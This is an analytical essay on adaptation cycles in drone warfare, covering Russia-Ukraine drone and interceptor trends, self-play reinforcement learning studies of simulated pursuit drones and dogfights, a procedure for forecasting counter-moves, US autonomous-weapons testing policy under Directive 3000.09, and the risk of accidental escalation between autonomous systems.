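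The return of armoured attacks in late 2025 is the best candidate for a cycle, since Russia had largely given them up and then gained ground with them. However, they became useful again because of fog, not because Ukraine had given something up to deal with attacks on foot. In game terms, this looks more like a temporary change of rules than a cycle. Thermal cameras then removed much of the attackers' advantage, even in fog.

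Steering drones through fibre-optic cable is a partial return to an older method. Soldiers have steered anti-tank missiles through wires since the 1950s, and jamming made cables attractive for small drones too. The return is only partial because armies never stopped using wire-guided missiles, and the cable-controlled drone was a new weapon. Radio-controlled drones also remained in use.

The move from propeller drones to jets, and then to faster interceptors, is mostly a race for speed. Russia is already developing drones that fly at 800 km/h (Mukhina, 2026, *Russia is building jet drones that fly 800 kilometers per hour*). Nothing suggests that slow drones get past fast interceptors more easily than fast drones do. Drapatyi says Ukraine stops 95% to 100% of ordinary Shaheds, but about 80% of jet-powered ones.

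Russia hasn't abandoned the propeller drone either. Vivdych's figures for late November imply that about 40% of the drones Russia launched that week were not jets. Russia may be mixing old and new weapons so that Ukraine can't prepare for just one kind, or it may just be using everything it can build. We can't tell which from the launch figures.

"Arms race" is therefore the better description of the drone war so far, although older methods have briefly returned a few times. Prices could change this. In August, about 40% of jet drones got past the defences, compared with 2% to 5% of propeller drones the previous winter. If each drone that gets through does equal damage, a jet was worth 8 to 20 times the price of a propeller drone. By late November, 23% of jets and about 9% of other drones were getting past, a ratio of only 2.6, though the others probably included cheap decoys, and Drapatyi's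 figures for December imply a ratio of at least four. If better interceptors push this ratio below the ratio of the two drones' prices, propeller drones will again give Russia more hits for its money, and it will have a reason to return to them.

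## Forecasting how autonomous military systems would adapt to each other

The wartime cases show how quickly people respond to each other, but they may be a poor guide to how two learning machines would. The closest evidence on machines comes from simulated chases and dogfights.

### Drones that learn to chase and escape

In *AgilePE*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained two small drones against each other in a simulated arena six metres wide. The pursuer tries to keep the evader in front of it and within three metres, and the evader tries to get out of view. The pursuer's score is the share of time it has the evader in view.

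The researchers tested later versions of the pursuer against one fixed evader, saved after 10,000 training updates, to see whether the pursuer was improving under plain self-play.

| Pursuer's training | Score in run 1 | Score in run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 updates | 0.728 | 0.712 |
| 20,000 updates | 0.551 | 0.456 |
| About 30,000 updates | 0.536 | 0.427 |

The pursuer got worse against this evader, but its scores against the evader it was training with did not show this decline. Those scores rose from 0.160 at the start to 0.909 and 0.793 for the final pursuers.

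This is clear evidence of forgetting, but not yet of a cycle. Whether run 1 contains a cycle depends on how the 10,000-update pursuer scores against the final evader, which the paper's cross-play tables include. If it scores below 0.728, the results would form a loop like the one in the attack-defence game, where each side can always gain by switching between its early and late versions. If it scores higher, the final evader would be worse than the early one against both pursuers.

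Tang and colleagues also compared self-play with fictitious play and prioritised fictitious play, both of which used only saved past opponents. Self-play had the best average in both roles when the three groups of trained opponents were weighted equally, which is surprising given how much it forgot.

That average depends heavily on the choice of opponents. Self-play pursuers came first only against self-play evaders, while pursuers from prioritised training came first against the other two groups of evaders. A simple scripted pursuer also kept self-play evaders in view 12% of the time, compared with 5% to 6% for evaders from the other methods. Each method had only two training runs, so some of these differences could be luck.

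Self-play most likely had a good average because the other two methods never trained against the current opponent. AlphaStar's developers saw the same thing and got their best results by training against a mix of current and past opponents, which Tang and colleagues didn't try.

Gavin and Bronz (2026) did use such a mixture in *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They trained three simulated drones carrying nets to catch a fourth. Half of the training episodes were against the latest opponent, and half were against past opponents, weighted toward the hardest. The table shows how often the pursuers caught the evader within ten seconds without a crash.

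| Pursuers | Against the self-play evader | Against the evader from mixed training |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 50.9% | 22.5% |
| Mixed training | 93.3% | 88.4% |

The 88.4% slightly overstates how good those pursuers were, because they had trained against earlier versions of that evader. But they also did far better than the self-play pursuers against the self-play evader, so familiarity with the evader can't explain the whole difference.

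These results contain no cycle. The mixed-training pursuers had the highest catch rate against all five types of evader in the study, so a team choosing among the tested pursuers would have no reason to switch. However, Gavin and Bronz didn't train a new evader solely to beat the finished pursuers, which might have exposed a weakness. One possible weakness is that the pursuers learned to drive the evader towards the edge of the arena's middle zone and count on it not to cross. In the simulation, the evader lost points for leaving that zone, but a real intruder would have no reason to stop at the edge.

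### Ten real flights

Tang and colleagues also flew one pair of self-play drones ten times in a real arena. No flight ended in a crash, and the pursuer had the evader in view 64.1% of the time, nearly the same as in simulation (63.8%). Compared with the simulation, the results varied about three times as much from flight to flight, and the evader flew about 16% slower.

These flights show that the trained behaviour carries over from simulation to real drones, but not how real drones would adapt to each other, because neither drone learned during the flights. The researchers had also picked this pair after trying several in preliminary flights. Each drone got the other's position from cameras around the arena rather than from its own sensors, and there were no obstacles or jamming.

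### Air combat

In *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues (2025) trained agents to control simulated F-16 and A-4 aircraft in close-range dogfights with cannon. The agents trained first by self-play, then against a random mix of agents from that stage. Selmonaj and colleagues call the second stage league-play, but it had no exploiters.

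In 1,000 one-on-one fights, the F-16 attack agent from the second stage beat its self-play predecessor 64% of the time and lost 15%. The A-4 agent won 56% and lost 19%. The later agents had trained for longer and had faced their predecessors in training, so these results don't show that the variety of opponents caused the improvement.

The US defence research agency DARPA has run three relevant programmes:

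- **AlphaDogfight** ended in August 2020 with a simulated tournament between programs from eight teams. The winner, from Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. The program knew exactly where the other aircraft was, and five fights gave the pilot little chance to find a weakness.
- **Air Combat Evolution** put such programs into a real aircraft. In 2023 an AI-controlled X-62A, a modified F-16, flew dogfights against a crewed F-16, with safety pilots on board. DARPA announced the flights in April 2024 without saying who had won. It has since started a programme called Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements, for combat at longer range between groups of aircraft.
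- **Gamebreaker**, a short exploratory programme that began in 2020, asked teams to measure the balance of commercial video games and find ways to upset it. DARPA hoped to apply the same methods to wargames. This is the closest of the three to forecasting how two forces would adapt, but DARPA doesn't appear to have published a test on a real military contest.

Air Combat Evolution offers some evidence on adaptation lag. Its team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during 21 test flights, so a small group can update one experimental aircraft quickly. Updating a whole fleet in wartime would take much more work.

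### How war differs from a game

Unlike game-playing agents, armed forces can't practise over millions of games under known rules or use a new strategy immediately, and this affects how likely they are to cycle through the same strategies.

| Difference | Effect on cycling |
|---|---|
| Payoffs are unknown and partly secret | Less likely to be regular, because a force may misjudge which option is best |
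| Trials are few | Less likely when advantages are small, because nobody can detect them |
| Each side sees little of the other's methods | Slower, but an old method may work again once the enemy has stopped preparing for it |
| Hardware changes slowly | Less likely for hardware, more likely for tactics and software, which can change many times while the hardware stays the same |
| People decide when to retrain a system | Slower, but the enemy has longer to exploit each version |

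Reliably distinguishing a 60% win rate from 50% takes about 190 trials. A force may not get that many comparable engagements before the equipment changes, so it will mostly react to big differences, such as a jammer that stops nearly every drone.

Cycles seem most likely in tactics and software, much as U-boat tactics in the Bay of Biscay cycled while the equipment mostly didn't.

### A forecasting procedure

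Suppose an attacker can send drones of type X or Y, and a defender can prepare defence x or y. The attacker has just switched from X to Y, and the defender is still using x. A forecaster wants to know whether the defender will switch to y within 90 days.

The first step is to list the options, including weapons that either side has tested but not yet used in large numbers. For Ukraine, a careful list would have included jet drones by late 2025.

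**2. Fill the payoff table with ranges.** A single number would hide how little anyone knows. In this example, the forecaster's ranges for the share of attacks that succeed are:

| | Defence x | Defence y |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack X** | 10–30% | 60–90% |
| **Attack Y** | 30–70% | 10–50% |

**3. Estimating how cyclic the contest is.** The forecaster draws many complete tables at random from these ranges and counts how many contain a loop. If every value within a range is equally likely, seven out of eight tables do. The cycle share is 1 for a table with a loop and 0 for one without, so it averages 0.875. In the remaining eighth, x is also the better defence against Y, so the defender has no reason to switch.

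**4. Estimate both sides' lags.** Each lag includes the time to notice the change, find an answer, get it approved and supply it in large numbers. Computation may be a tiny part of the lag, since Gavin and Bronz trained both sides in about five and a half hours on one graphics card. Past changes of a similar size are a better guide than training time. Suppose they suggest a 70% chance that a defender who wants y will have it in wide use within 90 days. The attacker's lag matters too, because the attacker might switch strategies before the defender is ready.

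**5. Predict the next counter, with a probability.** Suppose there is an 80% chance that neither a new weapon nor another move by the attacker changes the defender's plans first. The forecast is then

0.875 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.49

The switch to y is the obvious next move, but the chance of seeing it in time is only about even. A forecast several moves ahead would be less likely to be right, because it would depend on more uncertain steps and because learning can be chaotic.

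**6. Score the forecast.** The forecaster has to define success in advance, for example as the defender using y against more than half of attacks on day 90. A common measure is the Brier score:

Brier score = (forecast probability − outcome)²

Forecasts can be graded with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, while a forecaster who correctly gives events a 70% chance averages 0.21. It takes about 84 independent forecasts for that 0.04 advantage to reach twice its standard error. Wars offer few major changes to forecast, so it would be better to practise on small ones, such as switches to new radio frequencies.

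Few of these steps have been properly tested on military data. Historians and analysts have measured lags, though the length they find depends on which events they count from. Success rates exist for some pairs of weapons and defences, mostly those that met in combat, but a payoff table also needs rates for the pairs that didn't. The search for loops works on the interceptor results, but those come from a simulation.

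Forecasters have also made predictions about real weapons, such as the estimates of one month and six months for Ukraine's recovery against jet drones. But nobody appears to have published a scored series of such forecasts or a test of the whole procedure. Until someone does, the procedure's probabilities are best treated as a way to show the forecaster's assumptions.

### What the testing rules ask

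The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers semi-autonomous weapons and weapons that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The directive requires testing to give enough confidence that these weapons work as expected "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures".

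The directive requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. A modified version needs both approvals again if changes to its algorithms or to the expected enemy countermeasures put it outside the original approval. Officials must also monitor whether changes in a weapon or its surroundings call for more testing.

Some systems don't need the senior review, including operator-supervised weapons that defend a base against sudden or massed attacks by drones or missiles. These systems still have to meet the testing requirement.

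An exploiter test would suit this requirement well. The testers would freeze the weapon's software and train a simulated enemy to defeat it, allowing the enemy only equipment and tactics that a real opponent could plausibly have. That restriction matches the directive's word "practicable". The testers should also give the training process access to a copy of the software, because a real enemy may capture a working system.

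The testers would then try the most successful attacks on real hardware, because an exploiter can take advantage of faults in the simulator and its attacks may then fail in the air. Tang and colleagues' simulator, for example, left out air resistance, and their real evader was noticeably slower than the simulated one.

A search that finds no weakness is only weak evidence of safety, as the KataGo studies showed. The testers should therefore first check that their method can find a weakness they have planted, and should repeat the search whenever the software or the enemy's methods change.

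Repeated approval makes a force slower to adapt, though. If the enemy changes its methods every 60 days, but retraining takes 15 days and a new review takes another 60, the updated weapon would always arrive after the enemy had changed again. In the rotating-meta example, an agent that slow does worse than one that sticks to a safe mixture. The force could instead test and approve several versions together, since switching between them would stay within the original approval.

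The Pentagon is trying to shorten such delays. A new Autonomous Warfare Command is meant to help buying keep pace with technology (Oliverio, 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*). The command was still being set up in early December (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A November memo is meant to speed up approvals for weapons that shoot down drones (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

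On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a new version. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that the Pentagon should update its definitions of autonomous weapons, not replace them.

Congress may put the testing requirement into law. A Senate committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for checking that autonomous weapons work against adaptive adversaries. It would also create a database of failures and near misses. But Liang notes that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*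 that by mid-October the full House had passed its version of the bill, but only the committee had approved the Senate's.

Outsiders will struggle to judge how well any of this works. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) describes months of unsuccessful attempts to learn how the Pentagon was carrying out the reviews. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a published list of weaknesses would help an enemy, but the Pentagon could still publish its methods for finding them.

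### Could machines escalate a conflict by accident?

Opposing autonomous systems could react to each other faster than people can intervene. Hammond and colleagues warn that systems which adapt to each other can create dangerous feedback loops. They also expect autonomous systems to have a competitive advantage over those that wait for a person, which would push each side to remove the delay.

Stock markets offer a partial precedent. On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour, and automated trading added to the fall. Exchanges can halt trading during such a plunge, but no one has that power over both sides in a war.

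A minor incident could grow quickly if each side's system answered every attack with 1.2 times as much force. After ten responses, the force would be about six times what it was at the start. At ten seconds per response, this would take less than two minutes.

The counterargument is that real weapons are subject to limits that can slow or stop them. If a person has to approve each response and takes ten minutes each time, the same sequence lasts more than an hour and a half, long enough for leaders to talk to each other. Directive 3000.09 also requires a weapon to stop or request operator input if it can't complete an attack within the intended time and area. Weapons also don't usually learn during a battle. A new version has to be trained, tested and delivered first, so any cycle of two armies' weapons adapting to each other would take weeks or months.

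Deploying updates slowly is a good way to address concerns about fast learning, but it does little about fast reactions. Two systems with fixed software can still trigger reactions in each other if nobody has tested them together, and slow updates would then delay the repair.

Human approval helps only if people make different choices from the machine. If operators approve every response, force still grows sixfold, but more slowly. If they limit each response to 0.9 times the last, force falls to about a third of its initial level after ten rounds. Operators who have only a few seconds to decide, or who trust the machine's advice too readily, may not choose differently from it.

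US policy also doesn't guarantee that a person will approve each attack. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the directive's earlier version neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a "human in the loop". The 2023 version requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase open to interpretation. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argues that a Pentagon memo from January 2026 "apparently removed" even that requirement. The Senate committee's draft would restore it by law.

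The experiments on drones and dogfights can't settle this dispute. In all of them, each side has one task, and the fight ends when time runs out or someone loses. Escalation, by contrast, can leave both sides worse off. An agent that learns only to win has no incentive to avoid escalation, and an exploiter that searches only for ways to beat that agent won't look for ways to cause it.

A useful test would put a military's system in a simulation with several plausible versions of a rival's, start with a false alarm, and measure how often the fighting grows beyond a set limit. Repeating the test with realistic delays for human approval would show how much those delays help. Hammond and colleagues recommend similar tests for AI systems in general, which developers still mostly test in isolation.
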